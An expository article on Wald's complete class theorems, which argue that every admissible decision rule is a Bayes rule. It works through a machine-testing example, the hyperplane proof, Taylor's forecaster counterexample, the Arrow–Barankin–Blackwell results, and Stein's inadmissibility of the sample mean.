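# Complete class theorems as arguments that rational agents must be Bayesian

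## What is a decision rule, and when does one dominate another?

Complete class theorems are results in statistical decision theory, the mathematical study of how to choose when the outcome depends on facts the chooser does not know. Abraham Wald, a mathematician at Columbia University, proved the first of them in the 1940s. An argument about rationality now rests on them. It starts from the premise that it is foolish to follow a plan when another available plan does at least as well however the world turns out to be, and better in at least one case. The theorems then show that every plan without this fault is the best plan for some assignment of probabilities to the ways the world might be. The conclusion is that a rational agent acts like a Bayesian, someone who holds such probabilities, revises them by Bayes's theorem as evidence comes in, and takes the action with the lowest expected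 loss.

People who accept the mathematics disagree about how much follows from it. *On Experiments* (2025) concludes that Bayesian algorithms supply every rule "that a sensible decision maker should use". *From Thomas Bayes to Big Data* (2025) makes a much weaker claim, that someone whose software could run only Bayesian procedures could still solve most statistical problems.

Part of the complete class argument's appeal is that it points to a better plan for the decision an agent actually faces, rather than relying on a threat of loss. In the better-known Dutch book argument for probabilities, an agent whose betting odds break the laws of probability accepts a set of bets that is certain to lose money. Abram Demski's 2018 essay *Complete Class* objects that such arguments justify constraints on real decisions by pointing to trouble in imaginary games about money.

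### The parts of a decision problem

Suppose a machine is either fine or broken. These are the *states*, the ways the world might be, which don't depend on what the agent chooses. The agent cannot see the state, but it has a test that reads "fail" with probability 0.2 if the machine is fine and 0.8 if it is broken, and "pass" otherwise. The reading is the *observation* $x$, and its probability in state $s$, written $P(x \mid s)$, is the *likelihood*. The agent then takes one of two *actions*, running the machine or stopping it. A *loss* $L(s,a)$ measures how bad action $a$ is in state $s$. Here the loss is 1 for running a broken machine or stopping a fine one, and 0 otherwise.

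Economists and AI researchers mostly use utility or reward, where higher is better, so their formulas need a change of sign. MIT's lecture notes *Decision Theory* (2003) also point out that a loss usually measures how far a decision falls short of the right one, while a utility includes how bad the state itself is. The losses above, for example, leave out the harm of owning a broken machine that remains whatever one does about it. This omission doesn't affect state-by-state comparisons of plans, because including that harm would add the same amount to every plan's score in a given state.

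A *decision rule*, called a *policy* in AI research, is a plan that fixes an action for every possible observation. It can be written as a function $\delta$, where $\delta(x)$ is the action the agent takes after seeing $x$. Manski (2019) stresses in *Econometrics for Decision Making* that Wald judged these plans before the data arrive, and that a plan need not involve any inference about the state. For example, "Run the machine whatever the test reads" is a valid decision rule.

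The *risk* of a rule is its average loss in one given state, taken over the observations that the state may produce:

$$R(s,\delta) = \sum_x P(x \mid s)\, L(s,\delta(x)).$$

With two observations and two actions, there are four deterministic rules. One of them follows the test, stopping on "fail" and running on "pass". If the machine is fine, this rule errs only when the test reads "fail", which happens with probability 0.2. If the machine is broken, it errs only when the test reads "pass", which also happens with probability 0.2. The same arithmetic gives the other rows.

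| Rule | Risk if fine | Risk if broken |
|---|---|---|
| Always run | 0 | 1 |
| Always stop | 1 | 0 |
| Follow the test | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Go against the test | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The agent may also use a *randomised rule*, which means picking one of these rules by lottery. A randomised rule's risk in each state is the average of the risks of the rules in the lottery, weighted by each rule's chance of being picked. For example, tossing a fair coin to choose between "always run" and "always stop" gives a risk of 0.5 in each state.

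Wald chose to summarize a rule's performance in a state by its average loss. Manski mentions quantiles, such as the median, as an alternative that has had little attention.

### Dominance, admissibility and complete classes

A rule $\delta$ *dominates* a rule $\delta'$ when its risk is no higher in any state and lower in at least one:

$$R(s,\delta) \le R(s,\delta') \text{ for every } s, \qquad R(s,\delta) < R(s,\delta') \text{ for some } s.$$

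Some authors, including Demski, call the move from $\delta'$ to $\delta$ a Pareto improvement. Economists use this term for a change that helps someone and harms nobody, and here states replace people. A rule is *admissible*, or Pareto optimal, if no available rule dominates it.

Following the test dominates going against it, because its risk is 0.2 in both columns, compared with 0.8. It also dominates the coin toss. The other two deterministic rules are admissible. "Always run" is admissible even though it ignores the test and is certain to err if the machine is broken, because its risk is zero if the machine is fine. Any other rule sometimes stops the machine after at least one of the readings. Both readings can occur when the machine is fine, so every other rule has a positive risk in that state, and none can dominate "always run". Dominance can't be used to decide whether zero risk in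 one state makes up for certain error in the other.

Manski calls respect for dominance "close to universally accepted" as a prescription, but adds that there is no clearly best way to choose among the undominated rules. In the lecture notes *Statistical Decision Theory*, Rougier (2017) finds it hard to disagree with discarding dominated rules, but adds in a footnote that the two rules must be alike in other respects, such as the effort needed to compute them, which risk as defined above does not include.

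Rougier also warns that an admissible rule does not necessarily dominate an inadmissible one. For example, "always run" is admissible and going against the test is not, but switching from going against the test to always running would raise the risk in the broken state from 0.8 to 1. Switching to following the test would not raise the risk in any state. In a real problem, the statistician may know that some rule dominates the one in use without knowing which, and Rougier observes that statisticians sometimes use this as an excuse to keep using inadmissible rules.

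A set of rules is a *complete class* if every rule outside it is dominated by some rule inside it. If the inside rule need only be at least as good, the set is *essentially complete*. An agent loses nothing by confining its search to either kind of set. A complete class need not be small, since the set of all rules is trivially complete. If only the four deterministic rules are available, the three other than "go against the test" form the smallest complete class. Hult's *Decision theory* proves that if a complete class cannot be made smaller, it consists of exactly the admissible rules.

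There may be no smallest complete class. In an exercise in the MIT notes, the action is any positive number $a$ and the loss is $1/a$. A larger number always has a lower loss, so no action is admissible. The positive whole numbers still form a complete class, because for every other positive number there is a larger whole number with a lower loss. This is one reason to state theorems about complete classes and not only about admissible rules.

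### Priors and Bayes rules

A *prior* $\pi$ is a probability distribution over the states before any observation. It has *full support* if it gives every state positive probability. Averaging a rule's risk over the prior yields a single number,

$$r(\pi,\delta) = \sum_s \pi(s)\, R(s,\delta),$$

which statisticians call the Bayes risk. A rule that makes this number as low as possible is a *Bayes rule* for $\pi$. (The name invites confusion with Bayes's theorem, the formula for updating probabilities on evidence.) States with zero prior probability drop out of the sum, so, as *Statistical Decision Theory Respecting Stochastic Dominance* (2023) notes, a rule's performance in those states has no effect on its Bayes risk.

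If the agent gives "broken" a prior of 0.5, the four rules in the table have average risks of 0.5, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.8, and following the test is the Bayes rule. If the prior for "broken" is 0.1, the averages become 0.1, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8, and the Bayes rule is to run the machine regardless of the test result.

So far nothing in the definition mentions learning from evidence. The agent picks a whole plan in advance by averaging over states, and Bayes's theorem has not come up. It enters by swapping the order of two sums. Written out in full, the average risk is

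$$r(\pi,\delta) = \sum_s \pi(s) \sum_x P(x \mid s)\, L(s,\delta(x)) = \sum_x \sum_s \pi(s)\, P(x \mid s)\, L(s,\delta(x)).$$

Let $m(x) = \sum_s \pi(s) P(x \mid s)$ be the overall probability of seeing $x$. By Bayes's theorem the updated, or *posterior*, probability of state $s$ after seeing $x$ is $\pi(s \mid x) = \pi(s) P(x \mid s)/m(x)$. Substituting this in gives

$$r(\pi,\delta) = \sum_x m(x) \left[ \sum_s \pi(s \mid x)\, L(s,\delta(x)) \right].$$

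The bracket is the expected loss of the action $\delta(x)$ after updating on $x$. The plan's action after one observation appears only in that observation's bracket, and the weights $m(x)$ are never negative, so minimizing each bracket separately minimizes the whole sum. Choosing the best plan in advance therefore gives the same result as updating first and then choosing the best action.

Rougier calls this result "astounding", and it saves a lot of work. Ten pass-or-fail tests have 1,024 possible sets of readings, so there are 2 to the power 1,024 deterministic rules that map readings to "run" or "stop", a number with 309 digits. An agent that updates on the readings it actually gets only has to compare the two actions once.

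The equivalence does not quite hold when $m(x)$ is zero, meaning that the prior gives $x$ no chance of occurring. The bracket for $x$ then has no weight, so a Bayes rule can prescribe any action after $x$ is observed and still minimise average risk.

In the machine example with a prior of 1/2, a "fail" has overall probability 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5, and it raises the probability of "broken" to 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. Running now has an expected loss of 0.8 and stopping one of 0.2, so the agent stops. After a "pass" the two losses are swapped, so the agent runs the machine. The Bayes rule for this prior is therefore to follow the test, and its average loss is 0.2, as before. With a prior of 0.1 for "broken", a "fail" raises the probability only to 0.08/0.26, or about 0.31. Running still has the lower expected loss, so the Bayes rule for that prior is to run the machine whatever the test result.

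A "fail" multiplies the odds of "broken" against "fine" by four, and a "pass" divides them by four. Because the two mistakes are equally bad, the agent stops the machine whenever the updated odds are above even. It therefore follows the test if its prior for "broken" is between 0.2 and 0.8, always runs the machine if the prior is lower, and always stops it if the prior is higher. At exactly 0.2 or 0.8, it is indifferent between the two neighbouring rules. Going against the test is not a Bayes rule for any prior, because its average risk is always 0.8, compared with 0.2 for following the test.

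In this example, the admissible deterministic rules are those that are Bayes rules for some prior. Wald's theorem generalises this observation. With finitely many states, and under mild conditions, every admissible rule is a Bayes rule for some prior. The proof is a geometrical argument about the set of achievable risks. With infinitely many states, the conclusion is weaker. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) gives a version in which every admissible rule is either a Bayes rule or a limit of Bayes rules, under certain technical assumptions about the problem.

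### Wald and the game against nature

The theorem came out of a tradition that distrusted priors. Neyman (1962), in *Two Breakthroughs in the Theory of Statistical Decision Making*, explained why with examples. In a certain breeding experiment, Mendel's laws fix the probabilities of a plant's hidden genetic make-up at 1/3 and 2/3 before anyone counts its offspring, so Bayes's theorem applies with no extra assumption. But when a buyer inspects a sample from a lot of shoes, no comparable mechanism generates the number of defective pairs in the lot. Neyman thought that treating that number as random did "some violence against common sense". The statisticians of the 1930s looked for methods that control errors without a prior. The decisive step, in Neyman's account, was to notice that an action based on random data is itself random, so one can compute how often a rule will err in each state.

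Savage (1958), in *Recent Tendencies in the Foundations of Statistics*, described the same movement as a shift from asking what to believe under uncertainty to asking what to do. Wald gave the movement its general form. His 1939 paper treated estimation and hypothesis testing, until then separate subjects, as cases of one decision problem. It already contained loss, risk, admissibility, Bayes rules and minimax rules, though Schneeweiss (2005), in *Abraham Wald*, notes that they did not always go by those names. Jacob Wolfowitz, Wald's student and collaborator, thought it "probably Wald's most important single paper", according to MacTutor's *Abraham Wald*.

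Wartime weapons testing led Wald to extend the idea of a decision rule to cover when to stop collecting evidence. According to *From Wald to Savage* (Giocoli, 2011), a US Navy captain complained in 1943 that tests of naval shells went on long after an experienced officer could have told which firing method was better. Wald responded with a procedure for deciding after each observation whether to accept a hypothesis, reject it or keep testing.

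John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published their theory of games in 1944, and in a 1945 paper Wald recast the statistical problem as a game against Nature. The statistician chooses a decision rule, Nature chooses the state, and the rule's risk in that state is the statistician's loss. Both players may choose by lottery. A lottery over states is mathematically a prior, so priors enter the theory even if no one holds them as beliefs.

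The analogy is imperfect because a broken machine is not trying to beat anyone. In scissors-stone-paper, according to the MIT notes, an opponent who learns that a player favours one move can exploit it, and only playing each move with probability 1/3 is safe. Wald conceded that Nature could hardly be said to want the statistician to lose, but in a passage Giocoli quotes, he thought it "perhaps not unreasonable" to behave as if it did. This suggests using the *minimax rule*, whose highest risk across all states is as low as possible. In the machine example, that rule is to follow the test. Wald offered minimax as a reasonable solution when no prior is known or none exists.

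Wald proved the complete class theorem in a 1947 paper and included it in his 1950 book, *Statistical Decision Functions*. This did not make him a Bayesian. His 1939 paper had listed objections to priors but used them anyway because they helped in deducing theorems. In 1950 he repeated that they served "merely as mathematical tools" and that he was not postulating that any prior actually existed. He died in a plane crash in India that December. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Leonard Savage, who had worked in the same wartime research group, took the prior to be the agent's own opinion.

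## Why is every undominated rule a Bayes rule when there are finitely many states?

The finite theorem applies to decision problems with finitely many states, in which every rule has a finite risk in each state and the agent may randomise. In such problems:

- Every admissible rule is a Bayes rule for some prior.
- Every Bayes rule for a full-support prior is admissible.
- If there are also finitely many observations and actions, every admissible rule is a Bayes rule for some full-support prior, and every inadmissible rule has an admissible rule that dominates it.

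The proof treats rules as points in space and finds the prior by fitting a flat surface between two regions.

### Rules as points

With $k$ states, a rule has $k$ risks, so we can plot it as a point with those risks as its coordinates. For the machine, let the horizontal coordinate be the risk if it is fine and the vertical coordinate the risk if it is broken. "Always run" is then at (0, 1), "always stop" at (1, 0), "follow the test" at (0.2, 0.2) and "go against the test" at (0.8, 0.8). Lower risk means further left or further down, so one rule dominates another if its point is further left and no higher, or lower and no further right.

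The *risk set* is the set of points that the available rules achieve. A lottery over two rules has a risk in each state that is a weighted average of theirs, so its point lies on the segment between their points, and varying the weights covers the whole segment. A set that contains the segment between any two of its points is *convex*, so randomising makes the risk set convex. For the machine, the risk set is a rhombus with a deterministic rule at each corner.

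An agent reaches no new points by tossing a coin after the reading. Running the machine on a "pass" and tossing a fair coin on a "fail" gives risks of 0.1 and 0.6, the midpoint between "always run" and "follow the test".

The theorem would be false without lotteries. In an example from *Complete Class*, there are two states and nothing to observe. A safe action has utility 2 in both states, one gamble has utility 1 in the first state and 10 in the second, and another gamble has utility 10 in the first and 1 in the second. None of the three dominates another, so if they were the agent's only options, the safe action would be admissible. But it would not be a Bayes rule. The utilities of the two gambles add up to 11 in each state, so under any prior the better gamble has an expected utility of at least 5.5. If the agent can also use lotteries, a fair coin toss between the gambles has an expected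 utility of 5.5 in each state and dominates the safe action.

### From an admissible point to a prior

Let $\delta^*$ be any admissible rule, and let $r^*$ be the point with coordinates $r^*(s) = R(s,\delta^*)$. Let $Q$ be the set of all points, achievable or not, that have no coordinate higher than that of $r^*$ and at least one that is lower. In two dimensions, $Q$ is the region below and to the left of $r^*$, including the points directly below it and directly to its left, but not $r^*$ itself. A rule with its point in $Q$ would dominate $\delta^*$. Since $\delta^*$ is admissible, no such rule exists, so $Q$ and the risk set have no point in common.

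Both sets are convex. By the separating hyperplane theorem, a standard result in geometry, a flat surface fits between any two convex sets that share no point, with one set on each side. The surface is a line in two dimensions, a plane in three and a *hyperplane* in general. In algebra, this means that there are weights $w(s)$, not all zero, such that

$$\sum_s w(s)\,x(s) \;\ge\; \sum_s w(s)\,y(s)$$

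for every point $x$ in the risk set and every point $y$ in $Q$. The list of weights is the hyperplane's *normal*, the direction at right angles to it. Because $Q$ contains points arbitrarily close to $r^*$, the inequality also holds with $r^*$ in place of $y$:

$$\sum_s w(s)\,x(s) \;\ge\; \sum_s w(s)\,r^*(s) \quad \text{for every } x \text{ in the risk set.}$$

None of the weights can be negative. Suppose the weight on the first state were negative. For any positive number $t$, $Q$ contains the point that matches $r^*$ except that its first coordinate is lower by $t$. This point has a higher weighted sum than $r^*$, because lowering a coordinate with a negative weight raises the sum. But $r^*$ is in the risk set, so by the first inequality no point of $Q$ can have a higher weighted sum than $r^*$. The same argument works for every other state.

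The weights therefore have a positive total. Dividing each of them by that total gives numbers $\pi(s)$ that are non-negative and sum to 1, which is to say a prior. The second inequality then becomes

$$\sum_s \pi(s) R(s,\delta^*) \;\le\; \sum_s \pi(s) R(s,\delta) \quad \text{for every available rule } \delta,$$

and this is the definition of a Bayes rule for $\pi$.

*Bayes with No Shame* gives a variant of this proof that first enlarges the risk set with every point above it or to its right. The paper limits the result to finite risks, which matters for some common losses. Log loss, for instance, is infinite when a forecaster gave zero probability to what happened.

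The argument starts from an admissible rule, so it doesn't show that any exist. Some do exist when there are finitely many observations and actions, because the risk set is then bounded and contains its boundary. Let $r$ be the point of any inadmissible rule. Among the achievable points that are no higher than $r$ in any coordinate, there is one with the smallest coordinate sum. Nothing dominates this point, since a dominating point would also be in that group and would have a smaller sum. Because $r$ is dominated, the two points are different, so the rule at the new point dominates the rule at $r$. The admissible rules therefore form a complete class. It is also the smallest one, because a complete class can't leave out a rule that nothing dominates.

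### The priors of the machine example

In two dimensions, the prior is the slope of a line. Let $q$ be the prior probability of "broken". The points with average risk $c$ lie on the line

$$(1-q)\,x + q\,y = c,$$

where $x$ is the risk if the machine is fine and $y$ the risk if it is broken. The slope is $-(1-q)/q$. Lowering $c$ slides the line towards the lower left, and the Bayes rules are the last points of the rhombus that it touches.

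The lower-left boundary of the rhombus has two edges. From "always run" to "follow the test", the risk if broken falls by 0.8 while the risk if fine rises by 0.2, so the slope is −4. A line of equal average risk has this slope when $(1-q)/q = 4$, or $q = 0.2$. The edge from "follow the test" to "always stop" has slope −1/4, which corresponds to $q = 0.8$. Updating on the reading gave the same thresholds. Lines steeper than the first edge touch the rhombus last at "always run", and lines flatter than the second touch it last at "always stop".

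| Rule | Risks if fine and if broken | Priors $q$ for which it is a Bayes rule |
|---|---|---|
| Always run | 0 and 1 | 0 to 0.2 |
| Lottery over "always run" and "follow the test" | On the first edge | Exactly 0.2 |
| Follow the test | 0.2 and 0.2 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| Lottery over "follow the test" and "always stop" | On the second edge | Exactly 0.8 |
| Always stop | 1 and 0 | 0.8 to 1 |
| Go against the test | 0.8 and 0.8 | None |

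The same rule can minimise average risk under many priors. Someone who watches an agent follow the test can conclude only that, if it has a prior and minimises average risk, its $q$ is somewhere between 0.2 and 0.8. An agent with $q$ in that range could think the machine is probably fine or probably broken.

A lottery on one of the edges determines the prior exactly, but other lotteries on that edge share the same prior. With $q = 0.2$, the even lottery over "always run" and "follow the test" has an average risk of 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.2, and so does every other lottery over those two rules.

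### When can a Bayes rule be dominated?

For the converse, suppose that $\delta$ is a Bayes rule for a full-support prior $\pi$ and that some rule $\delta'$ dominates it. Then $R(s,\delta') \le R(s,\delta)$ in every state, with strict inequality in at least one. Multiply both sides by $\pi(s)$ and add over the states. Every $\pi(s)$ is positive, so the strict inequality survives the addition:

$$\sum_s \pi(s) R(s,\delta') \;<\; \sum_s \pi(s) R(s,\delta).$$

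This contradicts the assumption that $\delta$ has the lowest average risk. A Bayes rule for a full-support prior is therefore admissible.

The proof fails if $\delta'$ does better only in states with zero prior probability. For example, suppose we replace the machine's test with one that never reads "fail" when the machine is fine and reads "fail" with probability 0.8 when it is broken. Following the new test has risks of 0 and 0.2, so it dominates "always run", which has risks of 0 and 1. But an agent that is certain the machine is fine gives both rules an average risk of zero, so "always run" is a Bayes rule for that agent's prior even though following the test dominates it.

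*On Experiments* and the revised version of *Complete Class* both state in the finite theorem that a rule is admissible if and only if it is a Bayes rule for some prior. The new test is a counterexample to the "if" half, that every Bayes rule is admissible. A prior's Bayes rules are all admissible if they have the same risks, even when the prior gives some states zero probability, because a rule that dominated one of them would be another Bayes rule with different risks. With the original test, "always run" is the only rule with zero risk if the machine is fine, so it is the only Bayes rule for someone certain that the machine is fine, and it is therefore admissible.

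### The forecaster who always says 0%

The proof shows that the weights are nonnegative, but some may be zero, because the hyperplane can run parallel to an axis. Demski overlooked this when he first stated the theorem in *Complete Class*. He claimed that the admissible rules are exactly the Bayes rules for full-support priors, which he calls non-dogmatic. The researcher Jessica Taylor gave a counterexample in the comments.

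In her example, a forecaster states a probability $p$ that a coin will come up heads and pays the squared error, which is $(1-p)^2$ if it lands heads and $p^2$ if it lands tails. One policy is always to say 0%. It costs 1 if the coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Any other forecast costs something on tails, so no rule dominates this one. Now take a forecaster whose prior probability of heads is $q$. The average loss from saying $p$ is

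$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q),$$

which is lowest at $p = q$. Saying 0% is therefore a Bayes rule only when $q$ is zero. So it is admissible, and it is a Bayes rule for a prior, but not for any full-support prior.

With the loss on tails as the horizontal coordinate, the forecasts form a smooth curve from (0, 1) to (1, 0). The curve is vertical at the "0%" end, so the only line that touches it there without cutting into the risk set is also vertical. That line corresponds to a prior that puts no weight on heads. "Always run" in the machine example is at a sharp corner, where lines of many slopes touch the risk set without cutting into it.

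The difference between zero and a very small probability matters to a Bayesian because no evidence can raise a probability of zero. A theorem that yielded only priors assigning zero to some possible states would allow agents that can never learn that one of those states is the true one.

Demski agreed that his proof had assumed a strict inequality where the hyperplane theorem gives only a weak one. He thought his original claim might still hold with finitely many actions, since he couldn't see how to build a similar counterexample, but he didn't know how to prove it. He weakened the theorem to "some prior".

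### Arrow, Barankin and Blackwell

The answer follows from a theorem that Kenneth Arrow, Edward Barankin and David Blackwell published in 1953 in *Admissible Points of Convex Sets*. They proved that if a risk set is convex, bounded and contains its boundary, every admissible point is a limit of points that are optimal for full-support priors. Taylor's forecaster is an example. Always saying 1%, always saying 0.1%, always saying 0.01% and so on are each Bayes rules for a prior equal to the forecast, and their risks approach those of always saying 0%.

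Daniilidis, De Bernardi and Miglierina (2024), in *ABB Theorems*, sketch a proof that relaxes dominance. Ordinarily, a fall in risk in one state can't make up for any rise in another. Under the relaxed standard it can, if the rise is at most a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of the fall. Starting from an admissible rule, they look for a rule that is at least as good by the relaxed standard and has no relaxed improvement. Fitting a hyperplane at that rule now gives weights that are all positive. If some state had zero weight, lowering the risk there while accepting a small rise in a state with positive weight would be a relaxed improvement but would raise the weighted sum, which the hyperplane rules out. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks to zero, these rules converge to the original one, because no other rule is as good by the ordinary standard.

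If $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and the forecaster who says 0% moves to a forecast of $p$, the loss on tails rises by $p^2$ and the loss on heads falls by $2p - p^2$. This counts as an improvement under the relaxed standard for any $p$ up to about 2%. Among those forecasts, only the ones of about 1% or more have no relaxed improvement of their own. The procedure therefore finds a forecast between 1% and 2%, which is a Bayes rule for the prior that gives heads that same probability.

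With finitely many observations and actions, the limits are unnecessary. There are then finitely many deterministic rules, so the risk set is a *polytope*, a solid with finitely many corners and flat sides. For any full-support prior, the Bayes rules fill a face of the polytope, which may be a corner, an edge or a side. Since there are finitely many faces and each contains its own boundary, any limit of points on these faces is also on one of them. By the 1953 theorem, every admissible point is such a limit, so every admissible point is on one of the faces. Each admissible rule is therefore a Bayes rule for some full-support prior, and Demski's first statement was correct for finite problems. *Characterizing Pareto Optima* (Che, Kim and colleagues, 2020), a paper on social welfare, gives this argument in a footnote, with people in place of states and utilities in place of losses.

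Taylor's counterexample disappears if the forecaster has to round to whole percentages. The average loss depends on the distance between $p$ and $q$, so 0% is the best forecast for any $q$ up to half a percent, including priors such as 0.3% that give heads some chance. If the forecaster may report tenths of a percent, the upper limit drops to 0.05%. The limit is positive for every finite list of forecasts, but it is zero when the forecaster may report any number between 0 and 1. So in a finite problem, every admissible rule is Bayes for some prior that gives every state a positive probability, though the theorem gives no minimum for those probabilities.

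When there are infinitely many actions and two states, the admissible rules are exactly the limits of Bayes rules for full-support priors, under the conditions of the 1953 theorem. With three or more states, such a limit can be inadmissible. Che and colleagues adapt an example from the 1953 paper, given here with utilities changed to losses. For each small angle $t$, there is a rule with losses of $1 - \sin t$, $1 - \cos t$ and 1 in the three states. Another rule has losses of 1, 0 and 0. Each rule with $t$ above zero is a Bayes rule for some full-support prior that gives the third state very little weight. At $t = 0.1$, that weight must be less than half a percent. As $t$ shrinks to zero, the losses approach 1, 0 and 1, and the rule with losses of 1, 0 and 0 dominates the rule with those limiting losses.

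Che and colleagues characterized admissible rules exactly, without using limits. A rule is admissible if and only if it survives some series of rounds, at most one for each state. The first round keeps only the rules with the lowest average risk under some prior. Each later round does the same to the survivors with another prior, and the last prior must have full support. The forecaster who always says 0% is the only survivor of a first round whose prior puts all its probability on tails. With the test that never fails a fine machine, a first prior that puts all its probability on "fine" leaves a tie between "always run" and "follow the test". A second round with any full-support prior eliminates "always run", because it does worse if the machine is broken. The later priors thus determine what the agent should do about states to which the first prior gave zero probability.

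## What happens when there are infinitely many states?

With infinitely many states, an admissible rule may not be a Bayes rule for any proper prior. The standard example is the sample mean, used to estimate the mean of a normal distribution under squared error loss.

### A rule that no proper prior recommends

Suppose an instrument measures a quantity $\theta$, which may be any real number. The states are the possible values of $\theta$. The instrument's reading $x$ is normally distributed with mean $\theta$ and variance 1. The agent states an estimate $a$, and its loss is the squared error $(a-\theta)^2$. A decision rule for this kind of problem is called an *estimator*. The obvious estimator is $a = x$, the reading itself. Its risk is the variance of the reading, which is 1 in every state.

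For any estimate $a$, the expected squared error after updating is the posterior variance plus the squared distance from $a$ to the posterior mean. A Bayes rule therefore reports the posterior mean. If reporting the reading were a Bayes rule for some prior, we would have $E[\theta \mid x] = x$. The reading is also unbiased, meaning that $E[x \mid \theta] = \theta$. Averaged over the prior and the readings, the first equation gives $E[\theta x] = E[x^2]$ and the second gives $E[\theta x] = E[\theta^2]$, so

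$$E[(x-\theta)^2] = E[x^2] - 2E[\theta x] + E[\theta^2] = 0.$$

The average risk under such a prior would be zero. But the risk is 1 in every state, so its average is 1 under any prior, which means no such prior exists.

This calculation assumes that $\theta^2$ has a finite average under the prior. Another argument covers the remaining priors. Let $m(x)$ be the overall density of the reading, averaged over the prior. Differentiating the normal density gives

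$$m'(x) = m(x)\,\big(E[\theta \mid x] - x\big).$$

If the posterior mean equals $x$ everywhere, then $m'$ is zero everywhere and $m$ is constant. A probability density can't be constant over the whole real line, because its integral would be infinite.

The same formula suggests that a flat weighting, which gives equal weight to intervals of equal length, would work. Its total is infinite, so it is an improper prior, but Bayes's theorem can still be applied mechanically. Multiplying the flat weighting by the likelihood and rescaling gives a normal distribution for $\theta$ with mean $x$. Reporting the reading is therefore a generalised Bayes rule.

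Reporting the reading is also admissible. The proof uses a method due to the statistician Colin Blyth, which compares the rule with Bayes rules for flatter and flatter proper priors. For a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation $K$, the Bayes rule multiplies the reading by $K^2/(K^2+1)$, and its average risk is also $K^2/(K^2+1)$. Reporting the reading has an average risk of 1, which exceeds the minimum by only $1/(K^2+1)$.

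Suppose that some rival dominated it. Risks in this problem vary continuously with $\theta$, so the rival's risk would have to be lower by at least some amount $\varepsilon$ throughout some interval of length $\ell$. For large $K$, the prior gives that interval a probability of about $0.4\,\ell/K$, so the rival's average risk would be at least about $0.4\,\varepsilon\ell/K$ below 1. But no rule's average risk can be more than $1/(K^2+1)$ below 1, which is a smaller amount when $K$ is large, so no rival can dominate it. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $\ell = 1$ and $K = 100$, for example, the rival's average risk would have to be at least about 0.0004 below 1, but the largest possible reduction is about 0.0001.

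### Three or more quantities at once

Suppose the agent estimates $p$ quantities, each from its own independent reading with variance 1, and the loss is the sum of the squared errors. The quantities may be unrelated. Let $\theta$ be the vector of true values and $X$ the vector of readings. The plain estimator of $\theta$ is $X$. Its risk is $p$ in every state, and it is generalised Bayes for the flat prior whatever $p$ is.

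The proof above fails when $p$ is 2. The prior's probability for a small disc then falls as $1/K^2$, the same rate as the gap to the minimum, so these priors give no contradiction. Stein (1956) proved admissibility for this case in *Inadmissibility of the Usual Estimator for the Mean of a Multivariate Normal*, using a lower bound on a rival estimator's risk that depends on its bias. For three or more quantities, he proved that another rule dominates the plain estimator. In the acknowledgements, he credits two colleagues with helping to "break down my conviction that the usual procedure must be admissible".

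Stein's informal explanation is that the vector of readings tends to be too long. Its squared length averages $\|\theta\|^2 + p$, because every reading adds its own noise. When $p$ is large, this excess is predictable, and pulling the readings towards the origin removes part of it.

An explicit rule followed in 1961. James and Stein, in *Estimation with Quadratic Loss*, proposed

$$\delta_{JS}(X) = \left(1 - \frac{p-2}{\|X\|^2}\right) X.$$

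To find its risk, replace $p-2$ by an unspecified constant $b$. The error is then $(X - \theta) - bX/\|X\|^2$, and taking the average of its squared length gives

$$p \;-\; 2b\,E\!\left[\frac{(X-\theta)\cdot X}{\|X\|^2}\right] \;+\; b^2\,E\!\left[\frac{1}{\|X\|^2}\right].$$

James and Stein evaluated the middle term by a long calculation, but for $p \ge 3$ integration by parts gives it in a line:

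$$E\!\left[\frac{(X-\theta)\cdot X}{\|X\|^2}\right] = (p-2)\,E\!\left[\frac{1}{\|X\|^2}\right].$$

The risk is therefore $p - \big(2b(p-2) - b^2\big)\,E[1/\|X\|^2]$. The best choice is $b = p-2$ in every state, and it gives

$$R(\theta,\delta_{JS}) = p - (p-2)^2\,E\!\left[\frac{1}{\|X\|^2}\right].$$

This is below $p$ for every $\theta$, so the James–Stein estimator dominates the plain one. When every true value is 0, the ratio on the left of the middle-term identity is 1, so $E[1/\|X\|^2] = 1/(p-2)$ and the risk is $p - (p-2) = 2$ however many quantities there are. With ten quantities, the plain estimator has a risk of 10. The James–Stein risk is 2 if all the true values are 0, about 6.2 if they are all 1 and about 9.3 if they are all 3.

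Some of Stein's colleagues suspected that the result depended on a loss that grows without limit, but James and Stein found a similar estimator that beats the plain one under a range of losses that level off for large errors. The result does depend on adding up the errors. Stein considered a case in which one true value is large and the rest are zero. If there are 100 quantities and the large one is 10, good shrinkage roughly halves every reading. The total risk falls from 100 to about 50, but the squared error on the large quantity rises from 1 to about 25, so someone who cares only about that quantity has no reason to switch.

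The rule also pulls its estimates towards a point that the agent has to choose. Shrinking towards any fixed point, not just the origin, gives a rule that dominates the plain estimator. Stein noted that the plain estimator is the best of those that treat all locations alike, so any admissible estimator for three or more quantities "involves an arbitrary choice". A Bayesian makes that choice by picking a prior. The James–Stein estimator is also inadmissible, as James and Stein pointed out.

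In the machine example, dominance excluded only a rule that nobody would use, but in Stein's example it excludes one that statisticians had used since the nineteenth century. Stein's example also shows that a generalised Bayes rule can be inadmissible. The James–Stein estimator's advantage there shrinks to zero as the true values grow, but the failure can be worse in other problems. Duanmu and Roy (2021), in *On Extended Admissible Procedures and Their Nonstandard Bayes Risk*, describe such a case, in which one estimates a normal distribution's standard deviation from $n$ readings when the mean is also unknown. Jeffreys's widely used improper prior leads to an estimate that divides the sum of squared deviations by $n$ before taking the square root. Under the loss they consider, dividing by $n-1$ is better by the same amount in every state.

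### Repairing the theorem

Wald's own repair was to restrict the state space. In a 1947 version, the states form a *compact* set, which for points in ordinary space means one that is bounded and contains its boundary. The other conditions are that

- the probability density of the data varies continuously with the data and the state,
- the loss varies continuously with the state,
- the set of actions is compact, counting two actions as close if their losses are close in every state, and
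- every prior has exactly one Bayes rule.

Under these conditions, every Bayes rule is admissible, and the Bayes rules form an essentially complete class. The normal-mean problem, where the mean can be any real number, does not meet them.

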